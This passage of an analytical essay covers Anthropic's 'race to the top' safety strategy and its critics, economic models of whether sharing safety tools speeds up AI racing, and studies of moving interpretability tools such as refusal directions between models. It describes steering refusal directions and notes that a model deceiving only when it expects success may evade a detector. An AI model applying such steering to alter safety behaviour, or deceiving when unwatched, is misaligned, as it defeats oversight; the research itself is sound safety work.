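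Amodei's favourite example is interpretability. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from November 2024, one of Anthropic's first teams worked on it for three or four years with no commercial use in mind, and published the results. Other companies then started their own teams. Amodei thought some had been inspired by the research, while others worried about looking less responsible than Anthropic.

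There is also evidence that companies copy each other's policies. Anthropic published its first framework for managing catastrophic risk in September 2023. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones, many of them modelled on Anthropic's. Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, objects that this does not prove Anthropic caused the change, because all the companies were under similar pressure from regulators. CA23, though hostile to the overall strategy, thinks Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

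Copying can also lower standards. Williams and Freund fear that other companies will use Anthropic's 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding the public risk reports that Anthropic introduced at the same time.

### Keeping a tool or giving it away

The race to the top gives a safety tool's owner reasons both to keep the tool private and to share it. The tool sets its owner apart from rivals only if it is exclusive, but it can't make their models safer until they can use it or something like it.

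In the 2024 interview, Amodei said that when rivals set up interpretability teams, it "takes away our competitive advantage", and Anthropic has to invent something new that others aren't doing. On this view, going first earns an advantage that would last about as long as rivals need to catch up, so a tool they can copy in a month would earn its owner much less than one that takes them two years. A longer advantage gives the owner more reason to invest, but it also leaves rivals' models unprotected for longer.

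In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei instead tried to use exclusivity as a threat. He wrote that Anthropic would apply interpretability commercially "to create a unique advantage", especially in industries that place a high value on explaining decisions, and that competitors who didn't like this should invest more in interpretability themselves. Competitors could respond without seeing Anthropic's tool, as long as they believed that it worked and that customers wanted it. This is probably the best argument that a private tool can improve safety across an industry, although it means several companies pay to solve the same problem.

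The threat is weaker if the tool is secret, since rivals feel no pressure to match a tool they have never heard of. Anthropic's promise to copy better safeguards has a similar limit. Anthropic says it will make "a significant effort" to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and could adopt it at a similar or lower cost. It would rarely have such evidence about a secret tool, and a tool fitted to a competitor's models might cost much more to rebuild. Anthropic also doesn't promise to delay its own models while it catches up.

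Anthropic promises more if every competitor with a highly capable model can argue convincingly that it has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay its models until it can. This promise does not apply if even one of those competitors can't make that argument.

### What customers will pay for

Customers reward some kinds of safety. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's focus on safety has helped it win business from large companies. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei gives the example of mortgage assessments, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions. Lenders can't use a model whose decisions they can't explain, so a tool that provides good explanations would be worth money to them.

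Customers have much less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would hurt everyone. Suppose a tool prevents $8 billion of expected damage, spread evenly over the world's roughly 8 billion people, or $1 per person. A self-interested customer would pay at most $1 extra for a model with this tool, and would prefer other people to pay, since they would be just as protected. A large company has more to lose than one person, but it would still bear only a small part of the damage.

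A developer that competes for customers will therefore tend to build the tools that protect them. Some of this research may help with both kinds of risk. For example, a method that explains why a model rejected a mortgage application might also help explain why it tampered with a test. But a filter that stops a chatbot from embarrassing a bank is unlikely to reveal whether the model is deceiving its developer.

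Recruits may be a better source of pressure, because many want their work to benefit other people. Governments can also make developers pay for the harm they cause. Amodei's November proposals would keep existing liability law, which holds AI companies responsible for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but doubts that it could be enough alone, because a disaster might cost far more than any company could pay.

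### Whether a safety leader slows the race

A reputation for safety could also help a company go faster. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI systems could escape human control while racing to build them first. They also accuse it of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public, and conclude that it is "not a safe AI company". *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the signatories range from AI safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible.

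*AISN #86*, the Center's newsletter, reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the share sale (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Nobody knows how much of this it owes to its reputation for safety. But the accusation points to a weakness in the race to the top. If investors and recruits can't tell good safety work from good publicity, they will reward both, and the money can pay for a faster race. A private tool makes the two harder to tell apart, because outsiders have to take the owner's word for how well it works.

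The signatories add that Anthropic has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Williams and Freund agree that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. But they came to view the new policy more favourably, partly because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and partly because they had always doubted that it would pause. "Quietly" seems unfair, since Anthropic published the new version with a summary of the changes. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it the same day in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He notes that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but he accepts that the company had let people think otherwise.

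Other critics doubt that Anthropic should set the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but argues that his September proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would make rivals adopt tests that Anthropic already uses. Such rules could still make those rivals safer. The rules would be more worrying if they required a tool that only Anthropic could supply.

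Nate Soares, who signed the statement and writes online as So8res, is unsure whether a company can be right to build a dangerous technology because it could do so more safely than its competitors. But he is certain that a company that does so has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that led to its choice, as he explains in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026). He thinks Anthropic's leaders are not acting as their own stated fears require, though Amodei could point to his proposals for legislation and an international agreement.

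Amodei acknowledges a more basic problem in the November essay. He writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, which can pull others upward with more force, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He believes that Anthropic has handled this tension well on the whole and has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts the company, and sometimes does not.

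Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's example encourages rivals to improve their safety, but its progress also encourages them to build superintelligence sooner. He considers even the best current safety practice woefully inadequate, so he doesn't think the safety gains justify the faster progress. He also cites a footnote in which Amodei concedes that a company can lead a race to the top without having the leading model, though with less force. If so, a developer with the best safety tools and the second-best model could attract the same idealistic recruits and publish the same techniques, while putting less pressure on its rivals to hurry. Amodei's case for staying in front depends on how much influence that developer would lose by being second, which is unknown.

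## The case for sharing safety tools, and the risk that sharing speeds everyone up

A developer that worries about careless rivals could give them its safety tool. The developer would then have less reason to hurry, since a rival that deployed first would at least be using the tool. But the rival might hurry more, because the tool would make its own early release safer too. Economists have modelled both effects and reached different conclusions about how much of the added safety would remain.

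### Why sharing looks cheap

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* describes a scenario in which the United States has found a better way to detect deceptive outputs. If it classifies the method, its adversaries keep using less safe AI, and the risk that somebody loses control stays the same. If it publishes the method, their AI becomes safer. The United States still has the more capable models, because a deception detector doesn't help anyone train a bigger model. The paper also predicts that openness will attract researchers, who generally prefer to publish.

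The argument fits companies less well than states. A company can lose revenue by sharing a tool its customers value, as mortgage lenders value explanations, even if sharing it reveals nothing about how to build stronger models. The author doesn't expect states to share voluntarily, and calls on democratic institutions to force them to, much as they already force government agencies to accept audits.

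Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, has argued for sharing successful safety techniques widely but being more careful with demonstrations of what powerful AI can do, because they might encourage careless developers to race. He would keep a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, secret, since a thief could deploy the model with less care than its developer. He expects many hard cases, because some information helps people both to build AI and to make it safer. He also suggests that two companies that both prefer to go slowly could agree to share safety information, or even merge.

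The calculations below assume that the rival gets whatever help it needs to rebuild a tied tool for its own model, and that the tool then works equally well for both developers.

### The worked example with a shared tool

So far, only the owner in the worked example has had the tool. If the rival has it too, the rival's risk also falls from 0.30 to 0.15. Since losing is worth 20 and a disaster does 200 in harm, the rival's victory is now worth

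0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 200 = 17 − 30 = −13

to the owner, compared with −46 before. Deploying now is still worth 55. Waiting is worth 85(1 − q) − 13q = 85 − 98q, where q is again the chance that the rival deploys during the wait, so the owner deploys now if q exceeds 30/98, or 31%. The threshold was 23% with a private tool and 52% with none.

The size of the incentive is easier to see at a fixed q:

| | q | Deploying now | Waiting | Gain from deploying now |
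|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 0.5 | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| Private tool | 0.5 | 55 | 19.5 | 35.5 |
| Shared tool | 0.5 | 55 | 36 | 19 |
| Shared tool, hastier rival | 0.7 | 55 | 16.4 | 38.6 |

Making only the owner safer raises its incentive to hurry from −2 to 35.5. Making the rival safer as well lowers it to 19, because losing to the rival is now 33 less bad for the owner and has a 50% chance of happening, so waiting is worth 16.5 more. This is the benefit that advocates of sharing have in mind, and here it offsets less than half of the incentive that the tool added. The rival's greater haste alone then raises the owner's incentive from 19 to 38.6. If sharing raises q from 50% to more than about 67%, the owner has more reason to hurry than if it had kept the tool to itself.

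The rival's payoffs suggest that q could rise a lot. Before sharing, only the owner has the tool. Deploying now is worth 10 to the rival, while waiting is worth 70 if it can still deploy later and −13 if the owner goes first, so the rival deploys now only if it thinks the probability that the owner will go first is above 60/83, or about 72%. Once the rival has the tool, this threshold drops to 31%, the same as the owner's. Sharing therefore makes the rival much less willing to wait, although it makes the owner slightly more willing.

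Sharing removes the owner's safety reason for coming first. After sharing, deploying now is worth 68 more to the owner than letting the rival deploy, which is the 85% chance of avoiding disaster multiplied by the extra 80 from winning. The difference would still be 68 if a disaster did 2,000 in harm, because the expected harm is the same whoever deploys, as in Tan's model. With a private tool, the difference was 101 and grew with the size of the disaster. An owner that still hurries after sharing does so to win the prize, and sharing a safety tool doesn't remove that incentive. Tan's remedies are to make the winner share the prize or to make whoever deploys liable for the harm. In his two-player model, the liability must be twice the loss each player suffers, since a catastrophe hurts both.

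### Risk compensation

Risk compensation means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. A cyclist wearing a helmet may ride faster, for example, though usually not fast enough to cancel out the helmet's benefit. Competition could make the problem worse for AI. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive model of this effect. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app with Trager, introduces it with a puzzle in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every relevant company and government, yet several years later the systems in use are just as dangerous as before.

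In the model, each company faces a curve that gives the highest safety it can achieve at each level of performance. The breakthrough raises the curve, so a company that kept its performance the same would be safer. But it can give up some of the added safety for more performance. Its rivals can do the same, and each has to keep up with the others.

A small example, which is not taken from the app, shows how the gain can disappear completely. Two developers each choose a level of performance p, and a developer's chance of winning is its share of their combined performance. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability p/c, where c is 3 without a safety tool and 6 with one, so the tool halves the risk at every level of performance. A safe victory is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. The first developer therefore chooses p₁ to maximise

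(1 − p₁/c) × p₁/(p₁ + p₂)

If the two developers are evenly matched, a small increase in performance raises a developer's chance of winning at a proportional rate of 1/(2p) and lowers the chance of safety at a proportional rate of 1/(c − p). Each developer stops adding performance when the two rates are equal, which happens when c − p = 2p, or p = c/3. The risk, p/c, is therefore one third for any value of c. When both developers get the tool, they double their performance and are no safer.

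The result changes if there is a performance boundary, a level beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive. If the boundary is 1.5, it doesn't matter without the tool, because both developers choose 1. With the tool, they would like to choose 2 but have to stop at 1.5, so the risk falls to 1.5/6, or 25%. Any further improvement in safety would then reduce the risk without being offset by an increase in performance.

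| | Risk without a boundary | Risk with a boundary at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither developer has the tool | 33% | 33% |
| Only the owner has it | 32% | 30% |
| Both have it | 33% | 25% |

Sharing the tool helps if there is a boundary, but without one it is slightly worse than keeping the tool private. With a private tool and no boundary, the owner chooses 1.71 and the rival 1.13. The owner is safer than the rival and wins 60% of the time, which slightly lowers the overall risk. Sharing the tool gives up that reduction.

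The exact cancellation depends on the formula. Modeling Cooperation notes that, in the app, a safety improvement can even raise total risk, but only under restrictive assumptions that are very unlikely to hold.

The model implies, oddly, that a small improvement in safety tools is more likely to help if it goes to a developer that doesn't care about safety than to a moderately careful one. The careless developer is probably already at the performance boundary, so even a small improvement makes it safer. The moderately careful developer still has room to speed up, so only a large improvement is sure to help. However, the model leaves out the possibility that a safety breakthrough will encourage research that moves the boundary. AI capabilities have risen so quickly that a boundary may protect people for only a few months.

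### When every firm gets safer at the same rate

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, disaster can occur only when the leader's capability exceeds a safety threshold that both firms share, so any safety progress benefits both.

In the simplest case, the danger above the threshold is a constant λ per unit of time. Three other numbers matter. The speed of safety progress, g, is a fraction of the firms' maximum speed. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If firms respond only to the current state of the race, the outcome depends on how λ compares with two cutoffs:

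- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing. Either would gain by racing, whatever the other did.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. Even against a rival that never slows down, a leader would gain by slowing briefly to the pace of safety.

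In the middle region, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring this about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, which uses a more complicated hazard, a leader faces a rival that always races. The leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down until the rival catches up, and 0.3448 if it races from the start. The difference is small but enough to make the leader race. Likewise, in the worked example, an owner should wait if it is certain its rival will wait, and deploy if it is certain its rival will deploy, with or without the tool.

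A safety tool could push the firms toward racing or toward pacing. Suppose that α is 2, β is 1, g is 0.5 and λ is 0.6. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1, so both racing and pacing are possible. If the firms share an interpretability method that speeds up safety research and raises g to 0.75, the cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and only pacing remains possible. If they instead share a monitor that halves λ to 0.3, they can no longer sustain pacing. Firms that pace exactly along the threshold face no risk, while firms that race with λ at 0.3 have a 26% chance of disaster in the first unit of time. So although the monitor makes racing safer at each moment, it could make the outcome much more dangerous by causing firms to race when they would otherwise have paced.

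Fudenberg and Koh's model does not include tools, so treating them as changes in g or λ is an interpretation. But they prove that faster safety progress favours pacing and that a lower hazard favours racing. Both results hold in a wider class of cases, where the danger may also rise with distance above the threshold. Faster safety progress makes racing less dangerous, which alone would encourage racing. But it also lets a pacing firm grow faster, and the resulting drop in what the firm gives up by not racing outweighs the first effect.

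Even so, faster safety progress cannot always rule out racing. When safety advances almost as fast as firms can, firms that race get only slightly above the threshold. If the danger rises in proportion to their distance above it, and slowly enough, racing remains an equilibrium.

Tan's model leads to a different answer because the size of a shared disaster doesn't affect whether its players deploy. They expect their rival to deploy anyway, so waiting doesn't protect them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the more capable firm, so a leader that pauses makes both firms safer until the follower catches up. The difference between the models matters most when the follower is close behind and could soon cause the disaster itself.

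Sharing could also help by making progress visible. In an extension of their model, Fudenberg and Koh assume that rivals cannot see a new model until its owner deploys it after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly races during the delay builds a lead before its rivals can respond. At intermediate levels of risk, firms can therefore sustain pacing only if the delay is short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside each company, such as METR, could reveal internal progress sooner. Shared capability tests might therefore reduce racing even if they did not make any models safer.

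### How much of the gain survives

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much competition speeds up AI developers. In the paper, three companies race through a "takeoff" period, which starts with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Finishing early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three.

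When the companies race, they use half of their computing power for capability research, and the takeoff lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they use 0.06% for capability research, the takeoff lasts 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 6%.

Gan explains the difference by asking how much a month's delay must reduce the danger to be worthwhile. Under the common rule, a 0.25% reduction in cumulative hazard is enough to make up for getting the reward a month later. A racing company requires an 8.3% reduction. The same delay in the reward accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this. Another 0.5 points arise because each company counts only a third of the danger it creates, and the remaining 7.5 come from competition for the prize.

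These numbers describe a scenario, not a forecast. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the value of finishing early so that the companies choose to spend half their computing power on research. If the risk from racing is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%.

Gan also finds that companies would slow to the pace of the common rule if each published its findings about capabilities immediately. None could get ahead, so none would have a reason to compete on speed. Each company's research would advance all of them together, so each would take the full danger into account. This result does not apply to sharing safety tools, because a company that shares its probes but keeps its training methods secret can still win the prize by finishing early. Even for capabilities, the result requires complete and instant publication, and Gan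 notes that real companies publish late and keep some work private.

Gan's calculations about more productive safety research are closer to the effect of a shared tool. If every company learned 25% more from its safety research and nobody changed speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the companies would respond by raising the share spent on capability research from 50% to 61%, so the chance would fall only to 66%. If safety research were twice as productive, the chance would be 32% at the old speed and 44% at the speed the companies would choose. In the cases Gan tests, the faster race cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety gain.

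Most of the gain remains because increasing the research share speeds up the takeoff only slightly. By Gan's formula, raising that share from 50% to 61% shortens the takeoff from 18 months to about 17. Diminishing returns have much the same effect as a performance boundary. A tool that also made capability research more productive would weaken that effect.

### Sharing in return for restraint

An owner could attach a condition to sharing. In a preliminary draft, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a pact between two states trying to develop transformative AI. Ordinary discoveries along the way bring immediate benefits, but research can also cause accidents that hurt both states. Under the pact, the laggard does no research, and the leader shares an older discovery whenever it makes a new one. If either state breaks the pact, both go back to racing permanently.

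Both states can gain from this. The leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gets a steady supply of tested knowledge without paying for research. Accidents are also less frequent, because only the leader is trying new things.

Whether the pact works can depend on how far ahead the leader is. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, it works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the leader is one ahead, the laggard prefers to try to overtake. If the leader is three or more ahead, the leader has too little to fear from the laggard and would stop sharing. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, and it requires high stakes and ordinary discoveries of moderate value. If those discoveries are worth very little, a laggard far enough behind gives up without a deal, and if they are worth too much, no deal holds.

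Sharing knowledge can sometimes keep the laggard out of the race when paying it to stay out would fail. As the gap grew, the leader would eventually have no reason to keep paying, and the laggard would foresee this and refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can still threaten to start racing. The same reasoning suggests a problem with offering a tied tool as a service. A leader might let the laggard use its well-protected model online without explaining how the protection works. The laggard would then be no better able to race, and the leader could cut off access once it was far enough ahead.

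The model's precedent is the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons objected to a draft by the United States and the Soviet Union that offered them little in return for not building any. The final treaty promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons and only nine have them, though security guarantees from allies also help explain why so few do. Stafford and Trager acknowledge some evidence that countries receiving civilian nuclear help became more likely to seek weapons. One of the studies behind that evidence also found that joining the treaty made a country less likely to start a weapons programme. The nuclear case therefore supports sharing in exchange for a commitment more than it supports sharing alone.

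A safety tool might be a poor thing to trade in such a pact. In Stafford and Trager's account, the leader shares general AI knowledge, which is useful to a country that has stopped its own research. A laggard that isn't building advanced models has little use for a tool that makes them safer, unless the leader also shares a model to use it on. A promise between companies to stay out of the market would probably also break competition law.

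### Safety methods that also raise capability

A developer can share safety methods without giving up much of its advantage only if those methods don't help rivals build stronger models. Some clearly do, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and makes it both better behaved and more useful. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* accepts this but argues that monitors, interpretability tools and safety tests add very little capability. For methods that improve both safety and capability, the essay proposes leaving out the details that help with capability where possible, and otherwise accepting a small loss.

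*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) warns that work meant to make AI safer can hasten its dangers. For example, making a model more truthful can make it more capable in general. The paper recommends that safety researchers report how their methods affect general capabilities, and favour methods that improve safety more than ordinary progress would have.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends making safe designs perform better, so that developers lose less by using them. One example is an AI system that reasons in a form people can read. A developer that made such a system as capable as its rivals' systems would have good reasons to use it. Sharing the method would make other developers more likely to build systems that people can monitor, but it might also let some of them build more capable systems than they otherwise could.

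How serious this risk is depends on the tool. In the worked example, a rival starts with a 50% chance of deploying first, and that chance can rise by up to 17 percentage points before sharing gives the owner more reason to hurry than a private tool would. A probe that detects requests for help with cyberattacks is unlikely to teach a rival much about training, but a new training method could easily teach it enough to exceed that limit. The rival may also reach the limit without learning anything about capabilities, because the tool makes it feel safe enough to deploy.

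### Who would pay for a tool that everyone gets

A developer may put less effort into making a tool it expects to share. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that leading AI companies already neglect research into future catastrophic risks, and cites reports that some have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities.

A similar problem can arise between a developer and its customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to its model to several competing firms. Safety training benefits all of these firms, but the developer can negotiate fees that cover only part of that benefit, so it may invest too little. Tsoy's model covers everyday failures, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice. The problem would presumably be worse for catastrophes, because customers have even less reason to pay to prevent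 them.

The classic model of shared research is by d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*. Two firms do research to cut their production costs and then compete to sell a product. A fraction σ of the benefit of each firm's research spills over to the other for free. If each firm decides alone how much research to do, it chooses

x = M(2 − σ) / (4.5K − (2 − σ)(1 + σ))

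where M is the gap between the highest price any customer would pay and the original cost of making one unit. K is larger if extra sales lower the price more sharply or if research gets expensive more quickly. If the firms choose their research budgets together but still compete for customers, each chooses

x = M(1 + σ) / (4.5K − (1 + σ)²)

With M at 35 and K at 2, which are invented numbers, the results are:

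| Spillover | Research per firm, deciding alone | Benefit per firm | Research per firm, deciding together | Benefit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Half | 7.8 | 11.7 | 7.8 | 11.7 |
| Full | 5 | 10 | 14 | 28 |

When the firms decide alone, full spillover halves the research each firm does, whatever M and K are. Critics of compulsory sharing fear this effect. But each firm also gets the full benefit of its rival's research, so its costs fall by as much as they would have without spillover. This result depends on the two firms discovering different things. If both built the same probe, each would have only its own 5 units of benefit.

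When the firms decide together, each considers how its research affects the other. If more than half of the benefit spills over, they do more research than they would if they decided separately. With full spillover, they do nearly three times as much in this example. If less than half spills over, they do less, because each firm's research mostly helps it take customers from the other. A tied tool has little spillover if rivals have to rebuild it from scratch, so an agreement to set safety budgets jointly might reduce this kind of research unless the developers also agreed to help one another use the results.

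In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model of research that cuts costs, helping a rival hurts a firm's own business. Research to prevent catastrophes differs because a developer that fears a disaster at a rival benefits when the rival becomes safer. This gives the developer a reason to keep investing even if it has to share the results, though it may still prefer to let the rival pay for the research. Joint research would address that problem, and d'Aspremont and Jacquemin note that American and European competition rules already allowed firms to share the costs and results of research. Gan points out that joint limits on the speed of development also raise antitrust questions.

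## Whether interpretability tools work on other developers' models

Sharing a safety tool helps a rival only if the rival can use it. The calculations in the previous section assumed that the rival could rebuild a tied tool for its own model. Since 2025, researchers have been testing whether they can translate a tool from one model's activations into another's, which would take less work than rebuilding it. This often works for simple tools on openly available models. Results are more mixed for larger tools, and few tests have involved models with very different architectures.

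### Translating a direction

Many interpretability tools are directions that researchers find, like the refusal direction, by subtracting one average from another. Suppose model A computes two activations for each statement it reads. They average (4, 5) on true statements and (1, 1) on false ones, so A's truth direction is (3, 4). Model B computes three activations for each statement, so A's two-number direction can't be used on B as it stands.

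But suppose also that whenever both models read the same statement, B's activations follow from A's:

b₁ = 2a₂ + 5, b₂ = a₁ − 1, b₃ = a₁ + a₂

The constants 5 and −1 shift every statement equally, so they cancel when we subtract one average from another. A's direction (3, 4) therefore becomes (2 × 4, 3, 3 + 4) = (8, 3, 7) in B. This matches the difference between B's average activations, which would be (15, 3, 9) on true statements and (7, 0, 2) on false ones. We found B's truth direction without labeling any of B's statements as true or false.

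In practice, researchers have to estimate the map. They run the same prompts through both models, record the activations, and find the matrix W that minimises

Σ ‖yᵢ − xᵢW‖² + λ‖W‖²

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the activations of A and B on prompt i, each with its average subtracted. The first term penalises prediction errors and the second penalises large entries in W, with λ setting the balance. This method is called ridge regression. The prompts need no labels, because the method only requires running both models on the same text.

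To use model A's probe on model B, researchers translate B's activations into A's and then apply the probe's weights. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fit a separate map from B to A for this, because a map from A to B has no exact inverse when the models have different numbers of activations.

### How much of the effect survives

The broadest test so far, from November 2026, is by Armstrong and colleagues at the University of Houston. They used 11 chat models from five families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral), with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. They could take a tool from any model and apply it to any of the other ten, which makes 110 pairs.

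The researchers moved three tools between models. The first, a refusal direction, should make a model refuse harmless requests. The second, a correctness direction, picks answers to multiple-choice questions. To build it, the researchers took 50 questions with known answers, subtracted the average activations for the wrong answers from the activations for the right one, and averaged these differences across the questions. The model's choice is then the answer whose activations lie furthest along this direction. The third tool is a probe that distinguishes positive film reviews from negative ones.

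For refusal and correctness, the researchers measured recovery, which is the share of the effect of the receiving model's own tool that the borrowed tool reproduces:

R = (E_borrowed − E₀) / (E_own − E₀)

E₀ is the result with no tool. If a model refuses 2% of harmless requests with no tool, 82% with its own refusal direction and 42% with one borrowed from another model, recovery is (42 − 2)/(82 − 2), or 50%.

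The results depended heavily on which prompts the researchers used to fit the map. Their general map used 5,400 ordinary questions from nine subject areas. They then added unlabelled task prompts, which resemble the text the tool deals with. For refusal, they added 256 harmful and 256 harmless requests. They did not use any of the task prompts to build or test the tools.

| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | Correctness (ARC) | Correctness (TruthfulQA) | Sentiment accuracy |
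|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| General questions and task prompts | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| General questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Maths questions only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| No map, random direction | 1% | −150% | −6% | 52.2% |

ARC consists of school science questions, and TruthfulQA consists of questions about common misconceptions. A negative recovery means the tool's answers were worse than the model's answers without it. The receiving models' own sentiment probes were right 89.5% of the time, so the probe borrowed with task prompts was just as good. Recovery for refusal was 102% (95% confidence interval 99% to 106%), so the borrowed direction was probably about as strong as the model's own.

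The random directions served as a control, because a hard enough push in any direction might change a model's behaviour. They had almost no effect, so the transferred refusal direction must have carried something specific to refusal. In one example, the researchers asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to name three jobs in computer programming while adding a refusal direction from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Llama answered normally when they used the general map, but refused when the map included task prompts.

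Transferring refusal directions between models took very few task prompts. With only 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests added to the general questions, recovery averaged 102%, although the worst of 500 runs reached only 44%. Model family and size made little difference. Recovery was 102% both within and between families, and a direction from the smallest Llama model steered the 70-billion-parameter one with 101% recovery. On the ARC questions, however, directions from the two smallest models sometimes made answers worse.

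Armstrong and colleagues counted a model as a recipient only if its own tool worked. This ruled out Mistral's model as a recipient for refusal, which left 100 pairs, and the two smallest models for ARC. The results therefore show how well a borrowed tool matches the recipient's own working tool, but not that borrowing can supply a tool where the recipient's own would fail.

Recovery may also depend on how strongly the researchers apply a direction. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, moved directions from ordinary chat to AI agents within the same model. In all five possible comparisons, the direction looked weaker in agents than in chat at some strengths and stronger at others. Armstrong and colleagues used one strength for each recipient, but in one run they also averaged over a range of strengths. Recovery of refusal in that run was 67% with the general map and 95%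 with task prompts, so the main result holds.

Borrowing a direction from another model saves almost no work for refusal. A direction that the recipient's owner built from the same 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests had 97% recovery, and the only labelling needed was sorting the requests into those two groups. Borrowing helps more with correctness. The borrowed ARC direction was about as good as one built for the recipient from 25 labelled questions, though one built from 200 was clearly better. For tools this simple, a technical tie to one developer's models delays a rival by about as long as it takes to label a few hundred examples. A probe for cyberattacks would take longer, because realistic examples are harder to collect.

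### What the map has to cover

Task prompts help because a map can only capture differences that appear in its data. If model A's second activation, a₂, is the same for every prompt used to fit the map, the data don't show how a₂ affects B, and the penalty on large entries sets that part of the map to zero. A's truth direction (3, 4) then becomes (0, 3, 3), which is about 50 degrees away from the correct direction, (8, 3, 7).

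Armstrong and colleagues measure this problem with a coverage score:

c = ‖δS‖ / ‖δ‖, where S = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀX

δ is the direction in the source model, and each row of X holds the source model's activations on one prompt, with the average subtracted. Multiplying by S keeps the parts of δ along which the activations vary a lot and shrinks the rest. In the example, only the 3 in (3, 4) remains, so c is close to 3/5, or 0.6. A score of 1 means the prompts cover the direction completely.

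If the two models really are related by a linear map plus random noise, the angle θ between the expected borrowed direction and the recipient's own satisfies

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²)

where κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. With c at 0.95, the angle is at most 18 degrees if κ is 1, and at most 39 degrees if κ is 2.

Across more than 16,000 runs, tools with higher coverage generally worked better. Refusal recovery averaged 99% when coverage was at least 0.95 and 4% when it was below 0.8. Coverage also explains why the general map did so badly on ARC, even though 600 of its questions came from ARC. The correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a possible answer, but the general map was built from questions without answers.

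The same reasoning may explain an earlier result. In *Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026), three of the same researchers found that maps fitted on one kind of question failed on another in all 20 pairs of models they tried. In the new study, maps fitted on one subject again did worse on most other subjects than predicting the average activations. But a single map fitted on all nine subjects was nearly as accurate as nine specialised ones. The earlier maps therefore seem to have failed because they were used on kinds of question missing from the data they were fitted on, rather than because models organise different subjects in incompatible ways, as the earlier result had suggested.

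Coverage doesn't show which pairs of models will work well together, because that depends on κ. Armstrong and colleagues found a partial substitute. They replaced a recipient's activations with translated ones on ordinary prompts and measured how much its next-word predictions changed. Borrowing from the source that caused the smallest change raised refusal recovery with the general map from 54% to 67%, compared with 80% for the best source in hindsight.

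Knowing which prompts to add is a harder problem for safety. A list of harmful requests is enough for refusal. But a tool that detects deception might need prompts that make the receiving model deceive someone, and a model that deceives only when it expects to succeed may not do so in a test. The map could then have low coverage of deception, the behavior the tool is meant to detect.

### Less favourable results

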